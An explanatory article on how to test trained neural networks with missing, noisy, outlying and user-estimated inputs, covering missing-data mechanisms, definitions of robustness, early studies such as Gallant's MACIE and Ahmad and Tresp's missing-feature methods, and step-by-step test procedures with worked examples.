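# Testing neural networks with missing, noisy and estimated inputs

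## What can be wrong with an input, and what the network does with it

A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into one or more other numbers. It uses a large set of constants, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Before anyone relies on the network, its developers usually measure how well it performs on held-out cases, which were not used in training. These cases tend to be tidier than the records the network receives in daily use, because somebody has often checked them and removed the incomplete ones. In a daily record, a field may be blank, a sensor reading may fluctuate, a clerk may have typed 430 for 43, or a user may have entered a rough guess instead of a measurement. Testing with imperfect inputs aims to measure how much performance drops on such records.

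Poor inputs can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model for diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the retinal photographs because they had been taken in poor lighting. That model gave no grade when it could not use a photograph, but a network that takes a row of numbers usually has no way to reject its input, so it returns an answer whatever the numbers are.

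### What a trained network computes

The units of a neural network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The results go to the next layer, and the last layer's results are the network's output. The weights stay fixed after training, so a trained network is a fixed function that ordinarily gives the same output for the same inputs. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, write this function as ŷ = NN(x) and treat NN as a black box.

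Nothing in this arithmetic checks whether an input is correct. The network multiplies a body temperature of 372 by a weight just as it would 37.2. It can't multiply a blank, so the software either stops or fills the gap with a number, which the network then uses as if someone had measured it.

*GOTabPFN* (2026) tests a neural network for tables with very many columns. On Colon, a data set of 62 cases in two classes, the network classified 61 cases correctly (98.39 per cent). With every input replaced by zero, it classified 40 correctly (64.52 per cent), the same score as always choosing the larger class, which has 40 members. A reader who saw only the answers would have had no sign that the inputs were empty.

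### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has learned exactly the rule

y = x₁ + x₂²

Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. They follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve for two variables) with correlation 0.8, so a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, the network returns the right answer, 1 + 0.64 = 1.64.

This network is assumed to make no errors on true inputs. No real network is this good, but the assumption is useful because any error that appears after the inputs are spoiled comes from the spoiling alone.

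### Four kinds of defect

A **missing value** is an input left blank in the record, for example because the nurse had no time to take the blood pressure. The number used to fill the blank is the fill-in value, and statisticians call choosing it imputation. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, separate values that nobody observed from values that do not apply. Their example of the latter is "time since previous contact" for a customer whom the firm has never contacted. No fill-in value can be correct there, and the blank itself is information about the customer.

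**Noise** is error that varies from case to case around the true value. Someone who steps on a bathroom scale three times may read 71.2, 71.6 and 71.3 kilograms. A scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a different fault, a constant bias, which averaging repeated weighings will not remove.

An **outlier** is a value far from the bulk of the data. It may be an error, like the age of 430, or true, like a man's height of 2.20 metres. Outliers are awkward to test because the network should discount the errors but use the true values. In a draft standard on statistical robustness tests, the international standards body ISO (2025) counts outliers and other rare events among the conditions that can occur inside a network's intended domain of use. On that view, a developer cannot dismiss poor results on rare but genuine cases by calling those cases abnormal.

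An **estimated input** is a value that a person supplies by judgement where the network's designers expected a measurement. For example, a homeowner without a floor plan might type "90 square metres" into an online valuation form. People round, and the same person may consistently guess too high or too low, so errors in estimates may not scatter evenly around the true value as noise does.

These categories overlap. Leng and colleagues point out that an observed value may be unreliable while an unobserved one may have a fair estimate, so they place both on a single scale of confidence, from no evidence to a fully trusted observation. A wild guess belongs at the bottom of this scale because it is worth no more than a missing value. Typing errors can also fall into more than one category. An age of 43 mistyped as 430 is an outlier, but if it is mistyped as 34, the result is an ordinary age and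 nobody will spot the error from its size.

Here is what each defect does to the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.8 when it strikes x₂.

| Defect in x₂ | Number the network receives | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Missing, with the mean as fill-in value | 0 | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| Noise of +0.1 | 0.9 | 1.81 | +0.17 |
| Outlier from a slipped decimal point | 8 | 65.00 | +63.36 |
| User's estimate of "about 1" | 1 | 2.00 | +0.36 |

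Over all cases the right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation √3, about 1.73, so only the output of 65 would look odd, while the other three wrong answers would look ordinary. Some input errors do no harm. If a clerk mistakenly adds a minus sign and enters x₂ = −0.8, the square removes it and the network still returns 1.64. The same error in x₁ gives −0.36. The damage depends on the function the network computes as well as on the size of the defect, which is the basic reason for running the network on bad inputs instead of just inspecting the data.

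### Why a value is absent

Statisticians call the process that determines which values are missing the missingness mechanism. The classification in use goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore this process. Stef van Buuren's online textbook explains the three classes using the example of a weighing scale in section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

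Values are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if every case is equally likely to have a gap. For example, if a scale's batteries run out, the weights of the objects that happen to be next in line are not recorded.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) if the probability that a value is missing is the same only within groups defined by the recorded data. For example, a scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If the surface is recorded, and failures happen at random among weighings on the same kind of surface, the missing weights are MAR. The name is misleading because the gaps can follow a strong pattern, as long as that pattern depends only on recorded values.

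If neither description holds, the values are *missing not at random* (MNAR). The standard example is a scale that fails more often for heavy objects, so whether a weight is missing depends on the weight itself. The textbook's other example is an opinion poll in which people with weaker opinions respond less often.

A tester should care why an input is missing, because the reason affects the size of the error. Suppose that in the small network x₂ is missing in about 16 per cent of cases, whatever the reason, and the software always replaces it with the mean, 0. The network then returns x₁ alone, which is too low by x₂². If x₂ is missing at random, the average shortfall in the affected cases is 1.00. If it is missing whenever x₁ is above 1, the average is 1.98, because high x₁ tends to occur with high x₂. If it is missing whenever x₂ itself is above 1, the average is 2.53.

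In data from the field, it is hard to tell the second situation from the third because the values that would distinguish them are missing. A tester who starts from complete cases and deletes values knows what was there, and can impose each mechanism in turn. The textbook calls MCAR convenient but often unrealistic, and adds that most simple fixes work only under it. A test that deletes values purely by chance may therefore make these fixes look better than they are.

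### What robustness means

ISO's draft describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, and the draft also requires an organisation to write down the intended domain of use and the disturbances it has in mind. Freiesleben and Grote define a claim of robustness more exactly, in four parts: the thing that should stay stable (the target), the thing that changes (the modifier), the range of changes considered (the domain), and the acceptable amount of movement in the target (the tolerance). The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

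For a trained network with imperfect inputs the target is its score and the modifier is the condition of its inputs. Robustness then means that, for each stated input condition,

score on clean inputs − score on degraded inputs ≤ pass mark

The left-hand side is the performance drop. If the score is an error, where larger is worse, the order of subtraction reverses. Under this definition, a claim that a network is robust must specify the kind and amount of input fault and the largest performance drop allowed. Here is a claim that someone can check: "With up to two of its ten inputs missing by chance, this network loses no more than three percentage points of accuracy."

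Robustness in this sense is separate from accuracy on clean data. A network that returned 1 for every case would have no performance drop under any input defect, but its mean squared error in the example would be 3 whether the inputs were perfect or absent. Levene and Harris make the related point that it makes little sense to measure the robustness of a model that fits the data badly.

Levene and Harris added random noise to the numeric inputs of trained networks and compared the error with the error on clean inputs, using a score on which 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. The clean error was 0.0203 for a breast cancer network and 0.1059 for a heart disease network. With noise about 0.3 times as large as the natural spread of each input, the level that the breast cancer network's error stays under with 95 per cent probability was twice its clean error. The curve they fitted for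 heart disease gives a factor of only about 1.29 at the same noise. The breast cancer network is therefore more fragile by ratio, but the heart disease network is more fragile by difference, because its error rose by about 0.030 compared with 0.020. Anyone who sets a pass mark has to say whether it applies to the ratio or the difference.

Work on faulty *training* data addresses a different question. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, sorted 274 publications and found eight different things that researchers call robustness. Disturbed inputs and missing data are two of them. Label noise, which means wrong answers in the examples from which a network learns, is a third. None of the eight is specific to estimated inputs. Developers also sometimes add noise to training data on purpose, to make a network more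 tolerant. Freiesleben and Grote call this improving robustness and distinguish it from testing robustness, which means examining a model that stays fixed. A fault inside the network, such as a dead unit or a corrupted weight, is also a separate problem, because it changes the function the network computes and leaves the inputs correct.

Inputs can also be altered deliberately to change the prediction. Balendran and colleagues reserve the term "attack" for this case, and *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* makes the same distinction between natural and adversarial robustness. If both inputs in the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.8 are wrong by exactly 0.1, each up or down at random, the output is wrong by 0.16 on average. An attacker picks the worst combination, two increases, and the output is wrong by 0.27 every time. The gap is modest with two inputs, but it is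 much larger for a small image of 784 pixels. If each pixel has equal influence and the output responds roughly in proportion, independent random errors typically combine to about 28 times the effect of one pixel (the square root of 784), while an attacker's errors add up to 784 times. A network can therefore cope well with natural noise and still fail under attack, so a good result on one test is poor evidence about the other.

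### The test in outline

The tester starts with a clean test set, which consists of held-out cases with the right answers and with inputs that are complete and as accurate as the available measurements allow. The tester then makes a degraded test set by copying the clean one and changing its inputs in a stated way, by deleting values, adding noise or replacing measurements with estimates. The tester runs the unchanged network on both sets and subtracts one score from the other. Because the cases and the weights are the same in both runs, only the inputs can account for the difference. ISO's draft uses the term "minimal pair" for two versions of a case that differ only in the defect.

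It also calls for setting the threshold before the assessment and, where possible, testing each disturbance separately before testing meaningful combinations. When the spoiling is random, the tester repeats the test with new random draws, because one spoiled copy is not enough.

When the correct answers aren't known, a variant of the test compares the network's output on the spoiled input with its output on the clean one. This measures stability, which is easier to measure than accuracy but less informative, because the network can give the same wrong answer on both inputs.

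Suppose we score the small network by its mean squared error, which is 0 on the clean test set, and pass it if the error rises by no more than 0.5. If we delete x₂ at random in 15.9 per cent of cases and fill in 0, the error rises to 0.48 and the network passes. If we instead delete the 15.9 per cent of x₂ values that are above 1, and again fill in 0, the error rises to 1.44 and the network fails.

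## The test designs of early neural-network practice

In the 1980s, writers on neural networks often claimed that the networks inherently tolerate incomplete and noisy inputs. *Function approximation using neural networks* (Marquez, 1992), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii, repeats two versions of the claim. Wasserman wrote in 1989 that networks can "see through" noise and distortion, and Lippmann wrote in 1987 that their many processing units make them highly robust and tolerant of faults.

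The claim rests on the argument that a network spreads its work over many units. A conventional program works through its steps in order, and one wrong bit can ruin the result. If a network has 100 hidden units (the units between the inputs and the output) that contribute about equally to the answer, and one fails, the network loses about one per cent of the total. This is a good argument about faults inside the network, but it doesn't apply to faults in the inputs, because a wrong input usually goes to all 100 hidden units and can shift all their contributions at once.

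A second input that carries the same information offers some protection. If a network averages two thermometers, an error of 4 degrees in one moves the average by 2 degrees, but with only one thermometer the reading is off by the full 4 degrees. How well a network tolerates bad inputs therefore depends on which inputs it has and how training has weighted them, and a developer can only find out by testing.

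### How MACIE handled unknown inputs

*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, an expert system that accepts incomplete inputs. An expert system is a program that gives the kind of advice a specialist would give. Most expert systems of the time followed hand-written IF-THEN rules, but MACIE used a trained neural network instead ("connectionist" is an older word for work with neural networks). When a user left inputs unknown, MACIE checked whether it already had enough information to reach a conclusion. If it didn't, it asked for the input that would help most.

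Gallant gives a small example with three possible conclusions and three yes-or-no inputs, where "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1. Each conclusion's score is a constant plus the weighted inputs, and the highest score wins. The user knows only that V2 is "yes", so the other two inputs add nothing to the scores yet.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Score so far |
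|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7, and the inputs V1 and V3 are unknown. The weights of V1 for these two conclusions are 3 and 2, so V1 can change the gap by at most 1. The same is true of V3, whose weights are −4 and −5. Together they can change the gap by at most 2, which isn't enough to close it, so MACIE rules out G2.

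G3 leads G1 by only 3, and V3 can change that gap by 9 because its weight is −4 for G3 and 5 for G1. MACIE therefore asks the user for V3. If the answer is "yes", G1 wins by 6 to 0, and if it is "no", G3 wins by 8 to −4. Either way, V1 could change the gap by only 1, so MACIE never needs to ask for it.

MACIE gives a conclusion only when no possible values of the missing inputs could change it, which is stricter than replacing each missing value with an average. The check is simple because each of MACIE's scores is a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs. It is much harder in a network with several layers and continuous inputs.

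The check, which protects against missing inputs, also assumes that the known inputs are right. If the user was mistaken and V2 is really "no", the scores so far become −3 for G1, −1 for G2 and −2 for G3, so G2, which MACIE had ruled out, now has the highest score.

### Clean and noisy data in training and in testing

To study wrong inputs, Gallant invented a factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. A fuel cell turns the two gases into water and electricity, and the electricity runs a lemon squeezer and a refrigeration unit. Each of eight readings is either "normal" or "problem". The network maps these readings to one of nine conclusions, which are eight different failures and "all working".

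The design had four steps:

1. List the readings that each failure would produce if every gauge were perfect.
2. Give each gauge a probability of being wrong, from 5 per cent for the taste of the lemonade to 25 per cent for the second hydrogen gauge. The gauges go wrong independently, so all eight are right only about 27 per cent of the time.
3. Weight the cases by how common and how important they are. Out of 78 weighted cases, 40 are "all working", 20 are hydrogen failures, and the other seven failures have 2 or 4 each. Hydrogen failures are rare but count as twenty times as important as normal operation.
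4. Train one network on the perfect readings and another on readings with fresh random errors at each training step. Then score both on groups of 1,000 noisy cases.

The network trained with noise got about 810 of 1,000 noisy cases right, and the one trained without noise got about 750. Gallant also reports both networks' results on noise-free cases, so the comparison covers training and testing with and without noise.

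| Training data | Score on clean cases | Score on noisy cases | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 100% | about 75% | about 25 points |
| With noise | 90% | about 81% | about 9 points |

A developer who tested only on clean cases would choose the first network, which is the worse one in use. Comparing only the drops in performance would also be misleading. The second network's drop is 16 points smaller, but only 6 of those points come from better answers on noisy cases. The other 10 come from worse answers on clean cases.

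Training with noise lowers the score on clean inputs because the best answer when gauges are unreliable can be wrong when they are perfect. Suppose that only the temperature reading shows a problem. If all gauges were perfect, the refrigeration unit must have failed. But the temperature gauge is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the 40 "all working" cases produce 4 false temperature alarms, while the 4 refrigeration failures produce only 3.6 true ones. The other seven gauges are equally likely to be right in both situations. The best answer to a lone temperature alarm is therefore "all working", and a network that gives this answer will misclassify a refrigeration failure with clean readings.

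Gallant notes that random guessing would score 111 and that always answering "all working" would score 513. The best score any method could reach is about 830, calculated from the known error rates by taking the best answer for each of the 256 possible sets of readings. The network's 810 is close to this limit, so most of its remaining errors come from the gauges, and a better network could not remove them. With real data, a tester rarely knows the error rates well enough to calculate such a limit.

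The experiment used the same noise rates in testing as in training, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a gauge became less reliable after the network was built. The scored test also had no missing readings, although readings in the factory are sometimes unavailable. The 1987 paper shows how MACIE handles unknown inputs but doesn't measure how often its conclusions are right in those cases.

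### Errors added to mortgage data

Bansal, Kauffman and Weitz (1992), in *Quantifying the Value of Models and Data*, carried out a similar test on real financial data. American homeowners can repay a mortgage early, and many do when interest rates fall. Investors who own bundles of mortgages can then only reinvest the repaid money at a lower rate, so they want to forecast the share of borrowers who will repay early each year. The data had 1,170 observations of 38 such bundles from April 1987 to February 1990. The eight inputs included the age of the mortgages, a measure of consumer confidence, and the ratio of personal income to personal spending.

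Bansal and colleagues compared a neural network with five hidden units to a linear regression, which forecasts with a weighted sum of the inputs. They treated the original data as perfect and built both models on them. They then picked a fraction of the values at random and changed each by a random percentage between −10 and +10. They measured total error by multiplying the percentage of values changed by the size of the change in per cent. The highest level was 100, with errors of 10 per cent in 10 per cent of the values.

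The paper scores the forecasts with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a forecast accounts for. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and always forecasting the average gives 0. On the original data, the network scored 0.785 and the regression 0.703. The paper concludes that the network was both more accurate and more robust to errors in the data.

The version published a year later is *Comparing the Modeling Performance of Regression and Neural Networks* (Bansal, Kauffman and Weitz, 1993). Its abstract reports that the regression made the more accurate forecasts, the reverse of the earlier version's finding. It agrees with the earlier version that the network's forecasts had more business value and were more robust to errors in the data. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't explain the reversal.

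The working paper's scores are weak evidence of accuracy because neither model was given a proper held-out test. The network was trained on half of the observations and scored on all of them, and the regression was fitted to all 1,170. Both scores therefore partly measure how well a model fits data it has already seen.

The evidence on robustness has a weakness as well. Bansal and colleagues summarised their results with a formula of this form, in which E is the amount of error:

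R² = 0.72 − 0.0007 × E + 0.000386 × E (last term for the network only)

At the highest error level, the formula gives a loss of 0.07 for the regression and about 0.03 for the network. But it uses the same starting point of 0.72 for both models, although the network started about 0.08 ahead. If the network had lost as much as the regression at every error level and kept its lead, the last term would still have been positive. The paper acknowledges that the network's better start may explain the result. A simpler measure of loss would have been each model's score on the original data minus its score on the degraded data.

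They also suggest that the network may have learned during training to tell errors from true values. That doesn't fit their design, because they treated the training data as perfect.

Another problem is that the test gave every input errors of the same percentage, although the regression's weights show that these errors had unequal effects. The weight of the ratio of income to spending is −174, so if the ratio is near 1, an error of 10 per cent moves the forecast by about 17 percentage points. The weight of the mortgage's age is 0.533 per year, so the same percentage error in an age of three years moves the forecast by only 0.16 points. Such a test can end up measuring the response to one or two inputs. Levene and Harris avoided this problem in their tests on medical data by scaling the noise to the natural spread of each input.

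The measure of business value is worth copying because it expresses an input error as a mistake in a decision, which a manager can understand more easily than a change in R². Investors protect themselves against early repayment by balancing mortgage securities against government bonds, and the forecast determines the proportions. In the paper's example, good data lead to 23 securities for every 1,000 bonds and faulty data lead to 28, about 22 per cent more. However, the measure covers only stability, because it compares the model's output on faulty data with its own output on good data.

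### Faulty training data

Two doctoral theses from 1992 tested robustness in another sense. Markham (1992), in *An exploration of the robustness of traditional regression analysis*, a thesis at Virginia Tech, compares regression with backpropagation networks. Backpropagation is the standard training method, which works backwards from the output error to find how each weight should change. Linear regression rests on assumptions about the data, and the thesis relaxes them one at a time, in four groups:

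- the number of cases and the amount of random variation in the outcome
- outliers, and distributions that are lopsided or have unusually heavy or light tails
- inputs that are strongly correlated with each other
- relationships that are not straight lines, and models that leave out a relevant input

The score is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs. The 1998 article *The effect of sample size and variability of data* uses the same score to compare the two methods on the first of these groups. Changing one condition at a time lets the tester link a worse score to a particular cause, but it can't show what happens when conditions combine, as they do in business data. Marquez says noise is always present in such data, outliers are frequent and inputs are often correlated.

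Marquez generated data from known formulas and varied the noise, the number and size of the outliers, and the correlation between inputs. He trained networks on these samples and compared them with a regression given the correct form of the formula and with regressions given a wrong form. The first comparison shows how far the network is from a model that starts with the correct form. The second is closer to ordinary practice, where nobody knows the correct form.

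Both theses test how well a method can learn from imperfect data, not how a finished network responds to imperfect inputs. An outlier in the training data can distort the fitted function and so affect every later prediction. An outlier in a finished network's input affects only the output for that record, though the effect can be severe, as the slipped decimal point in the previous section showed. A network could do well on one test and badly on the other, so a claim that networks "handle outliers" should specify whether the outliers were in the training data or in the finished network's inputs.

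### Random errors in a finished network

Derks, Sánchez Pastor and Buydens (1995), in *Robustness analysis of radial base function and multi-layered feed-forward neural network models*, worked on chemical measurements and came closer to the test that this subject requires. They kept the trained network fixed and disturbed only its inputs:

1. Measure the same thing several times. The spread of the repeated readings shows how large the random error in each input is.
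2. Choose a series of multipliers, written Ω, that run from near 0 up to 1. At Ω = 1 the errors have the size found in step 1, and at Ω = 0.5 they are half as large.
3. For each multiplier, add random errors of that size to the inputs many times, and run the network each time.
4. Calculate the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from its own mean.
5. Fit a straight line, log(variance) = a + b × log(Ω).

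Derks and colleagues use the slope b to measure sensitivity to noise. The constant a is the size of the output error when the inputs have their full measured error.

The small network from the previous section, y = x₁ + x₂², shows what the two numbers mean. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, with independent random errors of standard deviation 0.1 in both inputs, the output variance is 0.0358. Halving the errors reduces it to 0.0089, about a quarter, which corresponds to a slope of 2. At x₂ = 0 the slope is again about 2, but the variance with full errors is only 0.0102.

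The slope is about 2 in both places because small input errors usually produce proportional output errors, so the variance grows with the square of the input error. Since this holds for almost any smooth network, the slope is a poor way to tell a sensitive network from a robust one, and the constant a is more useful. The paper's results support this, as a case's position among the inputs affected the constant more than the slope.

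The design's main strength is that it takes its error sizes from repeated measurements, whereas a tester who adds errors of up to 10 per cent to every input has no such evidence for that figure. The design leaves out gross mistakes, such as a slipped decimal point, because errors drawn from a bell curve are almost never that large. It also leaves out instruments in worse condition than usual, because the multiplier never goes above 1. The variance of the output measures how stable the output is but does not show whether it is accurate.

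Computing time was a constraint. For one network, training took about 50 seconds and the robustness analysis about 30 minutes. Derks and colleagues kept the multiplier at or below 1 partly to save time.

One study tested two kinds of network on several simulated problems and one from the chemical industry. The results depended so strongly on the data and on how each network was set up that the study concluded little could be said about robustness as an intrinsic quality of a neural network. This counts against the claim that neural networks naturally tolerate imperfect inputs. If two networks of the same kind can differ so much, the test has to be run on the network that someone intends to use.

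### The standard of experiment and the advice to practitioners

These experiments date from a period when testing of any kind was often limited. Prechelt (1994), in *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, examined 113 articles on learning algorithms published in two leading journals in 1993 and the first part of 1994. For each article, he counted the problems used to test the algorithm and the other algorithms it was compared with. He classed problems as real if their data came from actual observations, realistic if their data came from a simulation with similar properties, and artificial if they were based on a simple formula.

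Of the 113 articles Prechelt examined, 70 per cent used no real problem, and 34 per cent used neither a real nor a realistic one. The share that made no comparison with any other algorithm was also 34 per cent. Prechelt set what he called a very modest standard of at least two real or realistic problems and at least one competing algorithm, and 82 per cent of the articles failed it.

The survey did not count tests with degraded inputs, though it mentions that many articles used a problem both with and without noise. It also measures only quantity, and Prechelt points out that a low count proves an evaluation was poor but a high count doesn't prove it was good. The lemonade and mortgage studies were not in his sample, but both would fail his standard because each used a single problem. With one data set, nobody can tell whether a result reflects neural networks in general or the peculiarities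 of those data.

Practitioners could find some advice in a list of questions and answers that Warren Sarle of the software company SAS maintained for an online discussion group. In the 2002 edition, *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 7 of 7*, Sarle observes that statisticians' work on missing data dealt almost entirely with training. A developer who has only a few incomplete cases can leave them out of the training data, but once the network is in use, a patient or customer with an incomplete record still needs an answer. Sarle refers readers to a few papers on making predictions with missing inputs and adds that much research remained to be done. His answer doesn't include a procedure for testing a finished network on incomplete records.

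Tests with values that users estimate are the most poorly documented. The mortgage study comes closest to such a test. Its list of likely errors includes typing mistakes, imprecise measurement of subjective data such as consumer confidence, and extrapolated economic figures, used when the latest ones are not yet available. But Bansal and colleagues represented all of these errors by the same random changes, which were equally likely to raise or lower a value, although people's estimates may be biased in one direction.

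None of the experiments described here asked people to estimate an input and then compared the network's output on their estimates with its output on measured values. Such a test needs both an estimate and a measurement for every case, but ordinary business records usually hold only one.

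## Testing with missing inputs

A missing input is the easiest defect to test because the tester can create one by deleting a value from a good record. The hard part is choosing deletions and fill-in values that match what will happen when the network is in use.

### The procedure

1. Score the trained network on the clean test set.
2. Choose which inputs to delete. Start with one input at a time, deleting it from every case. Then delete groups that tend to disappear together, such as all the results from one blood sample.
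3. Choose how many inputs to delete at once, up to the largest number that the network will have to do without in use.
4. Choose the missingness mechanism. To delete by chance, pick the cases by lot. To make the gaps depend on a recorded input, delete more often where that input is high. To make them depend on the missing value itself, delete more often where that value is high. Keep the overall share of deleted values the same each time, so that only the mechanism changes.
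5. Fill the gaps with the rule that the software will use in service. Take any averages from the training data, because a clinic that receives one patient's record has no test set to average over.
6. Run the unchanged network and report the performance drop for each input and for each number of missing inputs. Repeat any random deletions with new draws.

A network's overall score with 10 per cent of its inputs missing is an average over cases with different numbers of gaps. If a network has ten inputs and each has a 10 per cent chance of being blank, about 35 per cent of cases have no gaps, while 7 per cent have three or more. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well the network performs for a patient whose record lacks three values.

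A network with ten inputs has 1,023 possible sets of missing inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. With thirty inputs there are more than a billion, so the tester has to sample them, giving priority to the sets that occur in practice. The tester can do this by copying the pattern of blanks from real records onto complete ones. This preserves which fields go missing together, but loses any link between whether a value is missing and what it would have been.

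Complete records may also be unusual. If a hospital runs every test only on its sickest patients, a clean test set will consist mostly of very sick people, and the measured drop may not apply to anyone else.

### What to put in the gap

The simplest value to fill in for a missing input is zero, but an age of zero means a newborn, and a temperature of zero may mean freezing point. The input's mean in the training data is safer because it at least lies within the usual range. A more careful rule estimates the missing value from the available inputs, so if weight is missing, it gives a tall patient a higher weight than a short one.

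Other methods avoid a single fill-in value. The review *Pattern classification with missing data* (2009) distinguishes methods that handle missing values before classifying, methods that model the input distribution, and classifiers that accept incomplete inputs directly.

The rule for filling in missing inputs is part of the system under test, because the same weights can give a good answer with one rule and a bad answer with another. If a developer tests with a careful rule but the installed software inserts zeros, the test doesn't measure how well the installed software works.

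### The best prediction from the known inputs

Ahmad and Tresp (1993), in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, worked out the best that any rule for handling missing inputs could do in a classifier. They imagine a map with six regions, one for each class. Classes 1, 2 and 3 are in one row, in that order, and classes 4, 5 and 6 are in the other. The vertical position of a new case is known and puts it in the first row, but its horizontal position is missing. If nothing else is known, the right answer is a probability of one third for each of classes 1, 2 and 3. Filling in the mean horizontal position puts the case in the middle region, so the network reports class 2 with near certainty. Any other single value also gives a wrong answer, because it puts the case in one region when three are possible.

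The general formula follows in three steps. Write xᶜ for the known inputs and xᵘ for the unknown ones.

First, assume that the network is good on complete inputs, so that its output is the average outcome of all cases with those inputs:

NN(xᶜ, xᵘ) = E(y | xᶜ, xᵘ)

Second, when xᵘ is missing, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is E(y | xᶜ), the average outcome of all cases that share the known inputs.

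Third, those cases have different values of xᵘ. To get their average outcome, run the network with each possible value of xᵘ and weight each output by how likely that value is, given xᶜ:

E(y | xᶜ) = ∫ NN(xᶜ, xᵘ) p(xᵘ | xᶜ) dxᵘ

The integral sign stands for the weighted sum over all possible values. For a classifier, the probability of a class replaces the average outcome in the same formula.

The small network from the first section, y = x₁ + x₂², shows the difference between this average and a fill-in value. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ is missing. Among cases with x₁ = 1, x₂ has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

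| Rule | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the overall mean of x₂ | 1 + 0² | 1.00 |
| Fill in the mean of x₂ given x₁ = 1 | 1 + 0.8² | 1.64 |
| Average the outputs over x₂ given x₁ = 1 | 1 + 0.8² + 0.36 | 2.00 |

The extra 0.36 appears because the average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. For example, two past cases both have x₁ = 1, and their values of x₂ are 0.2 and 1.4. The network returns 1.64 for the mean x₂ of 0.8, but its outputs for the two cases are 1.04 and 2.96, which average 2.00. The formula averages the outputs, while a fill-in rule averages the inputs and then computes one output.

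For a patient whose x₂ is actually 0.8, the correct output is 1.64, which is exactly what substituting the conditional mean gives. The output of 2.00 is better only on average over all patients with x₁ = 1.

The weights in the formula matter as much as the averaging. A tester could miss this at x₁ = 1, where averaging over the whole population's values of x₂ also happens to give 2.00. At x₁ = 2, the population average gives 3.00 instead of the correct 4.92, because high values of x₁ usually come with high values of x₂.

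### Hand gestures with missing fingertips

Ahmad and Tresp tested the formula on a neural network that recognises seven hand gestures. Its ten inputs describe the positions of the five fingertips in a picture, two numbers for each. A computer model of a hand produced 4,368 complete training examples and a similar set of test cases. The researchers then deleted inputs at random from the test cases. They counted an answer as correct if the right gesture was among the network's top two. Random guesses would be correct about 29 per cent of the time by this measure.

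On complete test cases, where only the top answer counted, a standard network trained with backpropagation scored 93.3 per cent, and two networks built from bell-shaped units scored 92 and 91.4 per cent. When inputs were missing, the network that had scored 91.4 per cent consistently did best. With half of its inputs missing, it still had the right gesture among its top two answers about 90 per cent of the time.

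This network had an advantage because its units were located where the training examples were dense, so they could supply the weights p(xᵘ | xᶜ) as well as the classification. Ahmad and Tresp had no such weights for the backpropagation network, so they averaged its outputs as if every value of a missing input were equally likely. It did poorly. Filling in the mean for a missing input was also inadequate. A developer who chose between the networks by their scores on clean inputs would have picked the wrong one, as in Gallant's lemonade experiment.

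The formula was expensive to apply to ordinary networks. If a tester tries ten values for each missing input, five missing inputs require 100,000 runs of the network for a single case. Tresp, Neuneier and Ahmad, in *Efficient Methods for Dealing with Missing Data in Supervised Learning*, found a cheaper way, which borrows the missing values from similar training cases:

1. Measure how far each training case is from the new case, using only the inputs that are known. Call this distance dₖ for training case k.
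2. Give each training case the weight wₖ = exp(−dₖ² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Run the network once for each training case, with the known inputs from the new case and the missing ones from the training case.
4. Take the weighted average of the outputs.

As a formula, with xᵘₖ for the values borrowed from training case k:

prediction = Σ wₖ NN(xᶜ, xᵘₖ) / Σ wₖ

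With σ = 0.1, the value used in the gesture test, a training case at distance 0 has a weight of 1, one at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61, and one at distance 0.3 has a weight of 0.01. Distant cases hardly count, so the researchers used just the ten nearest. Each test case then takes ten runs, however many inputs are missing.

On the gesture task, an ordinary network with five of its ten inputs missing scored over 90 per cent with this method, but less than 60 per cent with the mean as the fill-in value. Both tests deleted inputs at random and used complete training examples, so the gap of more than 30 points comes from the fill-in rule. The result also shows that the standard network did poorly in the earlier experiment because it lacked sensible weights for the average. Once it had them, it did slightly better than the specialised network.

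### When filling in the mean does no harm

Filling in a missing input with its mean is common. According to Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data*, this is good enough only if the function is linear, meaning that equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output, and the missing input is independent of the other inputs.

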